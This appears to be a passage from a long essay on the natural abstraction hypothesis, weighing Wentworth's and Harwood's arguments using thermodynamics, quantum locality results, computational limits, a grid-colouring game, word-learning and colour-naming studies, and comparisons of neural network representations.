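Wentworth has accepted that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses even for a gas, his favourite example. Someone might care only about where one particular molecule is. Pressure doesn't reveal which half of the box the molecule is in, so it's hard to see why pressure, volume and temperature should be natural abstractions for this person. Wentworth answers that people can't freely choose which facts to track, because their measurements have limited precision. After enough collisions, only the usual large-scale quantities in those measurements help with prediction.

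Some of these quantities do help with the single molecule. Halving the volume of the box removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the molecule's position. Cutting the absolute temperature to a quarter halves the spread of its velocity in each direction, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty about each component of the velocity. If the person wants a much finer detail, such as the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position, even these quantities give practically no help, and the best summary is an empty one.

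Pressure, volume and temperature are natural relative to a set of possible measurements, and a different set might have different natural summaries. This dependence matters little in practice for the gas, because better instruments hardly delay the loss of information. The cameras are a harder case, because colour is a large, stable property that one camera easily detects and the other misses.

Harwood worries that each new counterexample will lead defenders to add another condition, until the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical abstractions. Wentworth's condition of general capability avoids this, but the hypothesis then implies less about observers who never build a filter. One could also call an abstraction natural if it works well on average across all possible observers. That would require choosing how much weight to give each observer, and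 the average would mean little if observers differed widely.

### Choices in thermodynamics

Thermodynamics is the best case for abstractions that belong to the system itself, but deriving it from the motion of molecules requires several choices that the laws of motion don't determine. A sceptic can argue from this that people construct pressure, temperature and entropy, and that other observers might construct something else. Some of the choices in the derivation matter much more than others.

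The first choice comes with the definition of entropy. Ludwig Boltzmann defined entropy by counting the low-level states that fit a large-scale description. Positions and momenta vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such states, and physicists must divide the possibilities into small cells and count those instead. Each molecule has three coordinates of position and three of momentum. Halving the width of the cells in all six splits each cell into 64 smaller ones and raises the entropy by 6 bits per molecule, although the gas hasn't changed.

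The extra 6 bits appear for every state of the gas, so they cancel when we compare two states. If a dilute gas expands into twice the volume at the same temperature, its entropy rises by 1 bit per molecule whichever cells we use, as long as they are small enough.

The change in entropy when gases mix depends on which differences between molecules an observer can detect. Suppose a partition separates equal amounts of two isotopes of argon at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. An observer who can tell the isotopes apart will conclude that the entropy rises by 1 bit per atom, because each atom now has twice as much room. An observer who can't will conclude that the entropy stays the same. Neither will make a wrong prediction about any experiment they can perform. They still agree about the pressure and the temperature, so some thermodynamic quantities depend on the observer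 more than others do.

The growth of entropy also depends on the level of description. Under classical laws, the entropy of the exact probability distribution over low-level states stays constant, and only a coarse-grained entropy increases. As with the scrambling of molecular positions, this increase is relative to observers with limited precision, which includes all known observers.

Reversible laws of motion also don't explain why entropy grows towards the future rather than the past. The usual explanation adds the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. The sceptic is right that the behaviour of a gas then depends on something outside the gas. But all observers share that beginning, so this dependence doesn't make thermodynamics relative to any of them.

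Finally, no single microscopic quantity corresponds to temperature. In a dilute gas, temperature tracks the average energy of the molecules' motion, but radiation in a hot oven also has a temperature, and it consists of massless photons. The sceptic concludes that temperature is a handy summary and doesn't mark a real division in nature. The same example can support the opposite conclusion, because a gas and radiation left together in an oven settle at a common temperature, which can then be measured from either one. A value shared by such different materials is a good example of redundant information.

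In quantum theory, physicists use decoherence to explain why large objects look classical. In this process, an object's quantum state becomes linked with its surroundings. The explanation first requires a deeper choice of how to divide the world into the object and its surroundings.

### Does physics supply the parts?

Quantum theory represents the state of an isolated system as an arrow of length one in an abstract space. The Hamiltonian, a mathematical operator, determines how the arrow moves and which energies the system can have. Neither the arrow nor the Hamiltonian comes with labels for particles or places. To find those, we have to divide the system into parts, which we can do in infinitely many ways. Even the four rooms of the cat's house can be described by two yes-or-no facts in three ways: floor and side, floor and pair of opposite corners, or side and pair of opposite corners.

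Physics might prefer the division in which influences are local, so that each part interacts directly with only a few others. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether the list of possible energies alone is enough to find such a division. They first showed that most lists don't permit one. Suppose a system consists of ten parts with two states each, and the parts interact only in pairs. We can specify any such Hamiltonian with

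1 + 10 × 3 + 45 × 9 = 436

numbers, for a constant, the ten separate parts and the 45 pairs. But the system has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 energies. A list of 1,024 energies chosen at random has zero probability of matching a Hamiltonian with only 436 adjustable numbers. With 20 parts, the comparison is between 1,771 numbers and more than a million energies.

Cotler and colleagues argue that when a local division does exist, it is almost always the only one. Their theorems show that if one suitable example in a given class of local Hamiltonians of fixed size has a unique local division, then almost all the others in the class do too. They looked for examples by computer, using rows of six two-state parts that all interact with their neighbours in the same way. In 1,000 trials, each with a new random Hamiltonian, the search never found a second local division within that class. They regard this as strong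 evidence but not a rigorous proof, and they only conjecture that the result holds for systems of any finite size.

One exception is the Ising model, which describes a row of tiny magnets that interact with their neighbours and with an outside field. We can treat the magnets as the parts, or use new parts that record, among other things, whether neighbouring magnets point the same way. Both descriptions have local interactions and the same energies. Like the rule 105 automaton, this system has a simple law for agreements between neighbours, so locality doesn't tell us whether to track the magnets or the agreements.

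Cotler and colleagues also mention a classical example in which four particles on a line that interact only when they touch are mathematically equivalent to two particles on a plane with non-local interactions. Locality is a reason to prefer the four-particle description, and likewise to start from the positions of two particles instead of their centre of mass and separation. It doesn't help with the gear, because every patch reveals both the speed and the temperature, and a preferred division into patches doesn't settle how to divide up what each patch reveals.

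The physicists Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh used this work to support a more ambitious claim, that space and everything in it emerge from the Hamiltonian and the state alone. *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (Cristi Stoica, 2021) argues that this can't succeed. Suppose a procedure takes only the Hamiltonian and the state and returns a division into parts. The state changes over time, but today's state and tomorrow's differ only by a rotation of the abstract space that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. Unless something else in that space is specified, nothing distinguishes the two days.

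Stoica proves that a procedure using only the Hamiltonian and the state can't return a division of the world that is both unique and able to register change. A unique division must rotate along with the state, so the world looks the same relative to it at all times. If a division can register change, other divisions fit the Hamiltonian and the state equally well, and someone has to choose between them. The proof covers any structure built from the Hamiltonian and the state, including three-dimensional space. A clock with one hand and a blank, perfectly round face has the same problem. The hand moves, but someone who can use only the face and the hand can't say how three o'clock differs from seven o'clock.

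Stoica's theorem is compatible with Cotler and colleagues' result because the two count divisions differently. Cotler and colleagues treat two divisions as the same if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. Stoica also compares how the state looks in each, and the same arrow can represent today's world in one division and tomorrow's in the other. The energies may therefore determine what kind of parts there are and how they interact, but not what those parts are doing. *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) adds that in some known cases, the same Hamiltonian and state of an infinite-dimensional system fit spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

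Stoica considers a case where the ambiguity may be harmless. If a finite system's energies have no simple ratios to one another, its evolution over time comes arbitrarily close to every rotation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. Choosing between divisions is then effectively the same as choosing a time.

Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio offered a unique division into parts as a counterexample in 2025. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replied that they had selected it by fixing infinitely many numbers that describe the entanglement, or quantum correlation, between the parts. If those numbers never change, the entanglement can't change, which contradicts experiments. If they follow a schedule, or if someone sets them at one special moment, the division is an extra input to the theory. Stoica compares this to putting in the electron's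 mass by hand and then claiming that it emerged from the theory.

Ordinary quantum theory avoids the problem by assuming from the start which operators represent the positions of which particles. In that sense, physics supplies a division. Observers whose instruments respond to what happens at particular places can all start from that division, even if nobody can derive it from the Hamiltonian and the state.

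## What it costs to do without natural abstractions

Harwood asked whether unnatural abstractions are useless in practice or nearly impossible to model the world with. Wentworth replied in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* that modelling the world without natural abstractions isn't quite impossible, but that using them takes far fewer resources. A highly capable system could do without them with exponentially more computing power (for example, to run a full quantum-level simulation), an enormous amount of data (such as exponentially many rounds of training), or both. He therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions in practice.

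The work a system requires grows exponentially if each added part multiplies that work by a fixed factor. If each extra particle doubles the work, ten more particles multiply it by about a thousand, and a hundred more multiply it by about 10³⁰.

Wentworth went on to distinguish three cases:

- A system can reason at the lower level and not use a given abstraction. Its reasoning is correct but costly.
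- A system can use an abstraction that doesn't match the world or its own lower-level model. This may be cheap, but its predictions will be wrong and its actions worse than they could be.
- A system can use natural abstractions. He thinks this is the only way to reason both cheaply and correctly.

Two capable systems can still differ, because each may use only some of the natural abstractions or be wrong about some things.

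Harwood asked about modelling the world with unnatural abstractions, but this answer is partly about a quantum-level simulation, which uses no abstractions at all. A mind that insisted on unnatural abstractions would make errors wherever they left out something important, and it would have to add low-level detail to correct those errors.

### Seventy-two rules or four

Harwood's own example is a game on a six-by-six grid whose squares start out black or white at random. The player sees the whole grid, and at each step it can either move a cursor one square or flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black square in the top half and one for every white square in the bottom half. Time is no constraint, since 71 steps are enough to visit every square and make every necessary flip.

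One program that plays perfectly has 72 rules, two for each square depending on whether it is white or black. Another program sorts the squares into "top half" and "bottom half" and needs only four rules. In the top half it flips a white square and moves on from a black one, and in the bottom half it does the reverse.

The 72-rule program already abstracts a lot, because no rule depends on the colours of the other 35 squares. A program with no abstraction would need 36 × 2³⁶ rules, one for every combination of colours and cursor position. The table also includes a program with the wrong abstraction, which makes the left half black and the right half white.

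| What the rules refer to | Number of rules | Score out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid and the cursor's position | about 2.5 trillion | 36 |
| The square under the cursor | 72 | 36 |
| Top half and bottom half | 4 | 36 |
| Left half and right half | 4 | 18 |

A score of 18 is also the average for a grid that nobody touches, so in this game the wrong abstraction is worth nothing.

The reduction from 72 rules to four is useful but not exponential. Adding one square to the grid adds two rules to the 72-rule program but more than doubles the size of the program that refers to the whole grid. The exponential growth Wentworth describes therefore applies to a mind that tracks every combination of details. A mind that deals with the details one at a time needs far fewer rules, as long as the details don't affect one another.

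Harwood imagined training two machine-learning systems on the game and penalising only one for long programs. Both could play perfectly, but only the penalised one would need "top half" and "bottom half". He concluded that systems must face similar constraints before they converge on the same abstractions. Constraints can also rule out abstractions that we form easily. He gave the example of a tarantula, which could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history and still have no good concept of Bulgaria.

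### Why most groupings need a list

The count of four rules leaves out the definition of "top half", which Harwood's code also omits. That definition is short (the row number is at most three), but we could write a four-rule program for any target pattern by calling the squares that should be black "group A" and the rest "group B". The rules would be the same every time, so only the length of the definition would distinguish a simple pattern from a speckled one.

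We can always define a two-way split of the grid with a list. We go through the squares after the first and write 1 if a square belongs with the first square and 0 if it doesn't, which takes 35 bits. A shorter definition is rarely available, because there are too few short definitions to go round. The number of strings of 25 bits or fewer, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁵ = 2²⁶ − 1.

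Each string can define at most one split, and there are 2³⁵ − 1 splits. So at most 1 split in 512 has a definition of 25 bits or fewer, ten bits shorter than the list. The same limit applies to definitions ten bits shorter than the list on a grid of any size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this bound for computer programs that mark where they end, which would lower the figure to about 1 in 1,024.

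Short definitions save data as well as memory. A learner that treats every pattern as equally likely has to see all 36 squares. Suppose another learner considers only patterns made by one straight cut along a grid line, with either side black. It can look at the two top corners first. If their colours differ, the cut is vertical, and otherwise it is horizontal. Three more well-chosen squares then locate the cut among its five possible places, for a total of five squares. On a 100-by-100 grid, this learner needs nine squares, while the learner that rules nothing out needs all 10,000.

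A learner that considered only 20 particular speckled patterns would usually need about as few squares as the one that considers straight cuts, because both choose from a short list of candidates. Either learner can get the right answer only if the actual pattern is on its list.

### The choice of language

The length of a definition depends on the language. We can pick any speckled pattern and invent a language that has a one-bit name for it. The standard measure of description length, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Its value changes with the programming language, but Finzi and colleagues note that the difference between any two general-purpose languages is at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string. This is because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other.

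A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters when we describe an image file of 8 million bits. For a grid of 36 squares, the translator may be far longer than the list we are trying to shorten, so the guarantee is useless. In every language, at most 1 split in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than its list, but which splits these are can vary between languages.

Someone who grew up with "grue" could start out favouring different theories from ours. Suppose "all emeralds are grue" takes 20 more bits to state than "all emeralds are green" in our language, and 20 fewer in theirs. If learners halve a theory's initial weight for every extra bit, we start out favouring green by about a million to one, and they favour grue by the same odds.

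The minimum description length principle adds the cost of the data to the cost of the theory. It recommends the theory with the smallest total of

length of the theory + bits needed to record the data, given the theory.

Until 2030 the second term is the same for both theories, so no number of emeralds examined before then changes which theory either side prefers. Suppose both theories allow for one exception in a thousand, and emeralds first examined after 2030 turn out green. Each of these emeralds adds about 10 bits to the grue theory's total. After three of them, the green theory is ahead by 10 bits even in the grue language, so the error would be short-lived. But a speaker who had chosen 2100 instead of 2030 would keep making it for decades.

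Description length therefore limits how many odd categories a mind can find simple, without determining which ones.

### Information that is present but out of reach

Running time matters as well as program length, because a short program may take too long to run. *Natural Abstractions* includes a one-way permutation that scrambles a random n-bit message X into Y. Y fully determines X, so H(X|Y) = 0, but nobody can feasibly compute X from Y.

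Finzi and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with the uncertainty that remains for an observer with limited computing time. The limit may grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, but not exponentially. They prove that for this observer, working back from Y to X leaves more uncertainty than working forward from X to Y. As messages get longer, the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. If the gap were smaller, the observer could guess messages often enough to break the scrambling. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

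They also tested something similar on rule 30, one of the cellular automata for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no closed summary. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, on pairs of rows eight steps apart. The networks learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but their predictions of the earlier row from the later one stayed well short of the best possible.

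In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of the starting row and had networks predict the row four steps later. The computing power needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the networks tried every way of filling the gaps. Wentworth described this kind of computational burden. The experiment also shows that his three cases are incomplete, because he assumes that there is a correct way of reasoning that takes little computation. When the researchers tried to train networks to predict rule 30 over 48 steps, training made no progress.

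Limits on computing affect natural latents too. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator stretches 128 bits into a million, and the two observables are the first and second halves of the sequence. Either half almost certainly determines the seed, and once we know the seed, neither half gives us any more information about the other. The seed is therefore an almost perfect natural latent. But two observers with limited computing time would see the halves as unrelated noise and have no use for a concept of the seed. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't apply to these observers, because the theorems require both observers' latents to account for a connection that neither observer can detect.

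On AXRP, Wentworth pointed out that an optimal strategy might encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, so that everything in between looks like noise. This takes little computation for a system that holds the key, while outsiders would need exponentially more to decode it. The computation needed to do without natural abstractions therefore explains why minds would want the information in them better than it explains why minds would store that information in a recognisable form. Wentworth expects recognisable structure to come from robustness, since training and evolution may favour strategies that still work when the data change slightly, or that have many close variants that work almost as well.

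Saving time can also require a longer program, the opposite of what happens in the pixel game. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rule 54, a cellular automaton in which small patterns called gliders travel along the row. The shortest program for predicting a distant row applies the rule over and over. A network without enough computing power to do that had to use another method, and the researchers think it learned to recognise gliders and what happens when they collide. With more computing power, it learned more of this structure. Past a certain threshold, a different network that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the best program became much shorter.

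The result supports Wentworth's view that minds use abstractions because they save computation. It also supports Harwood's point about constraints, because an observer above the threshold no longer needs gliders to predict the row. Finzi and colleagues caution that the case is unusual. For natural data, they expect brute force to remain infeasible and observers with more computing power to find more structure.

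### When costly becomes impossible

Some costs are too great for any machine that physics allows. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how much computing all the matter in the observable universe could have done since the big bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to

2E / πħ

elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd multiplied this rate by the age of the universe, using the energy of all the matter that could have affected us so far. The result is about 10¹²⁰ operations. He also found room for about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too.

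Since 2⁴⁰⁰ is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, a calculation of 2⁴⁰⁰ steps exceeds this limit. The estimate is rough, but even a large error would barely change the threshold. If Lloyd's figure were a hundred times too low, seven more doublings would make up the difference. The limit grows with the square of the universe's age, so doubling that age would add only two doublings.

Better engineering doesn't help much either. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A machine that reached this limit would complete about 2²⁰⁰ steps in a century. A computer made from the whole observable universe and running since the big bang would only double the exponent, to about 400.

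On ordinary computers, quantum-level simulation reaches the limit with surprisingly few particles. A full description of n entangled two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. *The problem of what exists* points out that for about 400 particles, the description would not fit in the universe. Wentworth's example of a costly alternative to natural abstractions is therefore impossible for any ordinary computer that stores the full description, even for a system far smaller than a speck of dust.

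A quantum computer avoids this exponential growth in resources because its own parts can be entangled. Lloyd treats 10¹²⁰ operations as the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the history of the universe. But such a computer would have to be at least as large as the universe, so no observer inside the universe could have one. *The problem of what exists* predicts that quantum computers with more than about 400 entangled components won't work as advertised. This would follow only if the description had to be physically stored, which standard quantum theory doesn't require.

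*Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* makes a related argument about high-level laws. If predicting a system from the lowest-level laws would take more than about 10¹²⁰ bits of processing, the system could obey further laws of its own without contradicting the lower ones. On this view, a large enough computational requirement would be a fact about how the world is organised. But the argument depends on the speculative premise that physical laws can be no more exact than the universe's information capacity allows.

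A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. On a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns, Harwood's game has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to write out a rule for each, but the four-rule program still plays it perfectly. *The problem of what exists* says that the number of possible proteins passes 10¹²⁰ at about 60 amino acids. Counting only the order of the 20 kinds of amino acid, the number passes 10¹²⁰ at 93, since 20⁹³ is the first power of 20 above it. Cells routinely build longer proteins than that without searching through the alternatives.

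To show that a task is impossible, then, we would need to know that every method takes too many steps, not only the obvious one. Nobody has proved this for one-way functions or for most other problems that seem to need exponential time. Predicting the motion of gas molecules far ahead is different, because chaos makes it impossible for a limited observer to get the necessary data, and no computational shortcut could replace that data.

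### Players with different goals

Harwood also used the pixel game to argue that minds with different goals will form different abstractions. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, player A scores as before, while player B gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the inner four-by-four block. Both players see the same grid and have to keep their programs short. Harwood suspects that A will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B "outer rim" and "middle square".

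Counting the squares supports him. Eight of the 18 squares in each half are in the middle, so knowing which half a square is in gives 0 bits of information about whether it is in the middle. If A filled the grid exactly as B wants, A would score 18, the same as if A had left the grid alone.

One reader replied that both players could share a board. A would then learn "outer rim" and "middle square" because it would have to predict where B will flip squares. This works if A can observe B for long enough, since their goals conflict on half of the squares. But the reply makes any category natural as soon as somebody nearby cares about it, including "grue" in a town full of grue-speakers.

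The honeybee dance example has the same problem. Defenders of the hypothesis can say that people learned what the dance means even though they are nothing like bees. Harwood answers that people learn it only if they specifically want to understand bees, and he objects to calling that natural convergence. The example therefore gives no reason to expect convergence by default.

Wentworth's view is much stronger. When Harwood asked, he confirmed he meant that even an agent with a bizarrely fine-grained goal, such as having particular atoms in exact positions, would use natural abstractions as a means to that goal. He had argued on AXRP that in a large world, most things are far away from any given agent, so most goals concern distant things. An agent can affect those only through whatever information survives the distance. For example, someone who wants to move an atom in another city still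 has to deal with roads, doors and electricity.

Harwood's game has no such intermediate steps. The cursor reaches every square directly, and no square affects any other. The game also doesn't reward general-purpose ability, which Wentworth makes a condition of convergence. Wentworth accepts that it would count strongly against the hypothesis if generally capable minds with different goals failed to converge.

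We can change the game to include what Wentworth has in mind. Suppose the grid is made of nine two-by-two blocks, and the four squares in a block always have the same colour and flip together. A can now score at most 30 and B at most 24, and both do best by thinking in blocks. Suppose a third player wants a particular speckled pattern, chosen at random. If it decides each block's colour by majority, it gets 24.75 squares right on average. If it ignores the blocks and corrects one square at a time, it keeps undoing its own work and averages 22.5. Although the three players want different things from each block, they all have a reason to learn about the blocks, because the blocks come from how the board works and not from anyone's goals.

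Harwood suggested a theorem that an agent can't pursue a goal any better than chance unless the goal is expressible in natural abstractions, which would settle the matter for fine-grained goals. This is too strong for the game with blocks, where the speckled pattern's score of 24.75 is well above the chance score of 18. It comes closer to the truth as the blocks get bigger. If all 36 squares flip together, the third player averages only 20.4. Wentworth makes a safer claim about means, which is only that an agent with such a goal would need natural abstractions to get as far as it can.

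### Degrees or steps

If natural abstractions are just the ones that take the fewest resources to use, naturalness could be a matter of degree. One reader of Harwood's post concluded this, adding that under a stronger version of the hypothesis, the resources required would rise in sharp steps. Wentworth does believe in steps, since he expects even narrow minds to draw on one discrete set of abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* allows for slight variation, because minds with different values or surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but claims that these differences are too small to form a continuum between one natural abstraction and the next.

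His three cases treat reasoning as either correct or incorrect, but errors vary in size. Newton's theory of gravity is easier to use than general relativity and slightly wrong. Harwood notes that an agent might have only goals for which Newton's theory is good enough. Such an agent would have no practical reason to replace it.

The pixel game shows how steps could arise even so. Suppose a player uses "top half" with a few squares on the wrong side. Each misplaced square lowers the score by only one point, so accuracy falls gradually. But the player also has to store which squares are misplaced. Specifying one square out of 36 takes about 5.2 bits, and specifying two takes about 9.3 bits, since there are 630 possible pairs. The altered versions are both less accurate and longer to describe, so the exact top half stands out from them.

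Mixtures of a gear's speed ω and temperature T are harder to exclude in this way. If our basic terms are ω and T, then 0.83ω + 0.17T takes longer to write than ω, and each further decimal place makes it longer still. But for someone whose basic terms are u = ω + T and v = ω − T, u is short to write and ω is the mixture (u + v)/2. Some quantities are shorter to write than others in both languages, but which ones are shorter depends on the choice of basic terms.

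No theorem yet shows that natural abstractions are discrete, and Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result doesn't separate ω and T from their mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested that evidence from actual minds and networks might test such claims better than more proofs would.

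## What people and trained networks use

People and trained networks already predict much of the world, so we can look at which abstractions they use. If one looks unnatural, it might still predict well in every setting where its user tries it, which would be strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It might predict well only on data like the data its user learned from, as we would expect of a bad abstraction. Or it might be an artifact of the method used to look inside the brain or network, if that method blends things that the system keeps separate.

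### Learning a word from one toy

When a child hears an adult call a passing Dalmatian "dog", the word could have a huge number of meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, list some of them, including all spotted things, all dogs except Labradors, and things that are dogs if first observed before next Monday but cats otherwise. The last closely resembles "grue".

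Xu and Tenenbaum tested which meanings people choose for a new word. They showed adults photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name, and asked which of 24 other objects had the same name. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. If the example was a Dalmatian, the 24 included two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Xu and Tenenbaum then ran a version with 36 three- and four-year-olds, who helped a puppet pick out his "blicks" and "feps" from a pile of toys.

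In a third experiment, with 36 children of the same age, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked "Is this a fep?" about each. A child who saw only one example heard its name three times, so every child heard the word equally often. The table gives the percentage of objects of each kind that people applied the word to.

| Learners | Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Same ordinary kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
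|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | one | 96 | 76 | 9 |
| Adults | three of the same narrow kind | 95 | 16 | 1 |
| Children (third experiment) | one | 96 | 40 | 17 |
| Children (third experiment) | three of the same narrow kind | 94 | 6 | 0 |

People who hear a new word used for three Dalmatians are much less willing to use it for a poodle than people who hear it used for only one. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with probability. Suppose there are ten equally common breeds of dog and a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word names. If the word means "dog", one example is a Dalmatian with probability 1/10, and three examples are all Dalmatians with probability 1/1,000. If it means "Dalmatian", both probabilities are 1. A learner who starts out favouring "dog" by 50 to 1 still favours it by 5 to 1 after one Dalmatian, but favours "Dalmatian" by 20 to 1 after three.

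There are nearly 17 million ways to pick out some of the 24 objects, and people ignored almost all of them. Adults chose an object from outside the example's broad category less than 0.1% of the time. They also moved between category levels in steps. After seeing three different kinds of dog, they extended the word to 91% of the other dogs but to only 4% of the other animals. This looks like good evidence that people draw on a discrete set of categories, though the choice of objects contributed to the result, because dogs, peppers and trucks have clear gaps between them and the experiment included no objects in those gaps.

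The experiments couldn't detect a grue-like meaning. Before Monday, a child who took "fep" to mean "dog until Monday, cat afterwards" would have picked the same toys as a child who took it to mean "dog". The calculation with Dalmatians doesn't exclude the grue-like meaning either, because every example before Monday is equally probable under both meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum built their model's list of candidate meanings from people's judgments of how similar the objects were, so the list never included grue-like meanings. Their model explains how people choose among ordinary categories, but it assumes that those are the candidates.

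*Word learning as category formation* also disputes the Bayesian explanation of the narrowing effect, because other mechanisms could make people generalise less after several similar examples. One way to test the Bayesian account is to vary the order and manner in which a learner sees the examples, which shouldn't matter if the account is right. Both sides accept that people learn ordinary categories from very few examples, but they disagree about how.

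### Naming colours

Colours are a harder test than toys because they shade into one another without gaps. The World Color Survey collected colour names in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. As *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) describes, native speakers named each of 330 coloured chips, and their answers give the probability that a speaker of a given language will use a particular word for a chip.

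A good colour vocabulary has to be simple as well as informative. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) defines both properties as mutual information. Complexity is I(M;W), the information that a word W carries about the meaning M in the speaker's mind. Accuracy is I(W;U), the information that the word gives a listener about the actual colour U. If β is the value of a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity, the best vocabulary is the one that minimises

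I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

This is the information bottleneck method. For example, suppose a colour wheel has eight equally common hues. When a speaker has a hue in mind, the actual colour is that hue half the time and each of its two neighbours a quarter of the time.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, one for each half of the wheel | 1 | 0.59 |
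| Two words, each covering two separate pairs of neighbours | 1 | 0.19 |
| Two words for alternate hues | 1 | 0 |
| Four words, one for each pair of neighbours | 2 | 1.19 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.5 |

Words for alternate hues are as complex as words for the two halves of the wheel, but the listener learns nothing from them, so no value of β makes them the best choice. The best number of words does depend on β: of these six vocabularies, the best has one word if β is 1.5, four if β is 2, and eight if β is 4.

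*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) found that real colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off, and that small changes in the single number β account for much of the variation between languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* notes that researchers have since applied the method to grammatical person, tense, and words like "this" and "that".

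This is good evidence that people avoid colour categories like the alternate hues. It is weaker evidence for discreteness, because β can vary smoothly. Speakers of two languages can divide the colours differently and both do nearly as well as possible, so there are many good vocabularies, and no single one that every speaker must adopt.

Individual speakers vary a great deal too. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports a study of the Hadza, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania. The average speaker named only about half of 23 coloured tiles, and "don't know" was the most common answer. Between them, speakers gave each tile about eight different names. Yet when a speaker gave a group of tiles the same name, the whole group lay within one of the colour categories that recur in languages around the world in 74% of cases. Among Somali speakers, the figure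 was 85%.

No Hadza speaker had all the recurring categories, and different speakers had different subsets. This fits the idea that many minds learn parts of one fairly small body of abstractions. But the percentages need a comparison with chance, because a group of one or two tiles can easily fall inside a single category by luck.

All these speakers have human eyes, so they might agree because of their biology. Experiments with neural networks partly test this. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required them to distinguish colours by sending messages. The networks developed their own colour words, which balanced accuracy and complexity in a very similar way to human languages. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on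 human biology. However, colours are usually given numerical coordinates chosen so that equal distances look equally different to people, so human vision can still influence such an experiment through the data.

The efficiency of the networks' codes depended crucially on discrete messages. So the sharp boundaries between colour words may come partly from the need to use separate words, rather than from the colours themselves.

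The way words pass between generations also seems to matter. In iterated learning, each generation learns from what the previous one produced. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, combined this with a communication game and obtained networks with efficient, human-like colour names. Iterated learning alone, communication alone, and a preference for convex categories, which include every colour between any two of their members, gave this result less clearly. The networks, like people, needed to learn from limited examples and to be understood, so this supports Harwood's point that shared constraints help to produce shared abstractions.

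### Comparing the insides of networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and the numbers that the inner layers produce are its representation of that input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different goals are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

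*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes three explanations for such convergence. Training may favour simple representations. Larger networks can represent more, so two designs are more likely to be able to reach the same solution. And fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. If each new task independently ruled out nine in ten of the remaining candidates, six tasks would leave one in a million. This last explanation is close to Wentworth's argument that general ability leads to convergence.

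How much convergence we find depends on how we compare networks. Suppose one network has a neuron for a gear's speed ω and another for its temperature T, while a second network has neurons for u = ω + T and v = ω − T. If ω and T are independent and vary equally, no neuron in the second network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the first. Matching neurons one by one will therefore show only partial agreement, even though the networks contain identical information. Fitting a linear map between the networks will show a perfect match, because adding and subtracting converts one pair into the other, but it won't reveal that only the first network has separate neurons for speed and temperature.

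The older evidence is mixed. *Natural Abstractions* notes that image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify pictures in a similar order. But in 2015 Li and colleagues found some features in one trained network that had no counterpart in another. This mismatch may only reflect the method of comparison, for the reason just given.

McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, generalised differently on later tasks. At least some runs must have learned an abstraction that was adequate in training but did worse outside it. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a shape. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the training examples in the same order.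 More than one internal description worked for these networks, though that doesn't make any of the descriptions unnatural.

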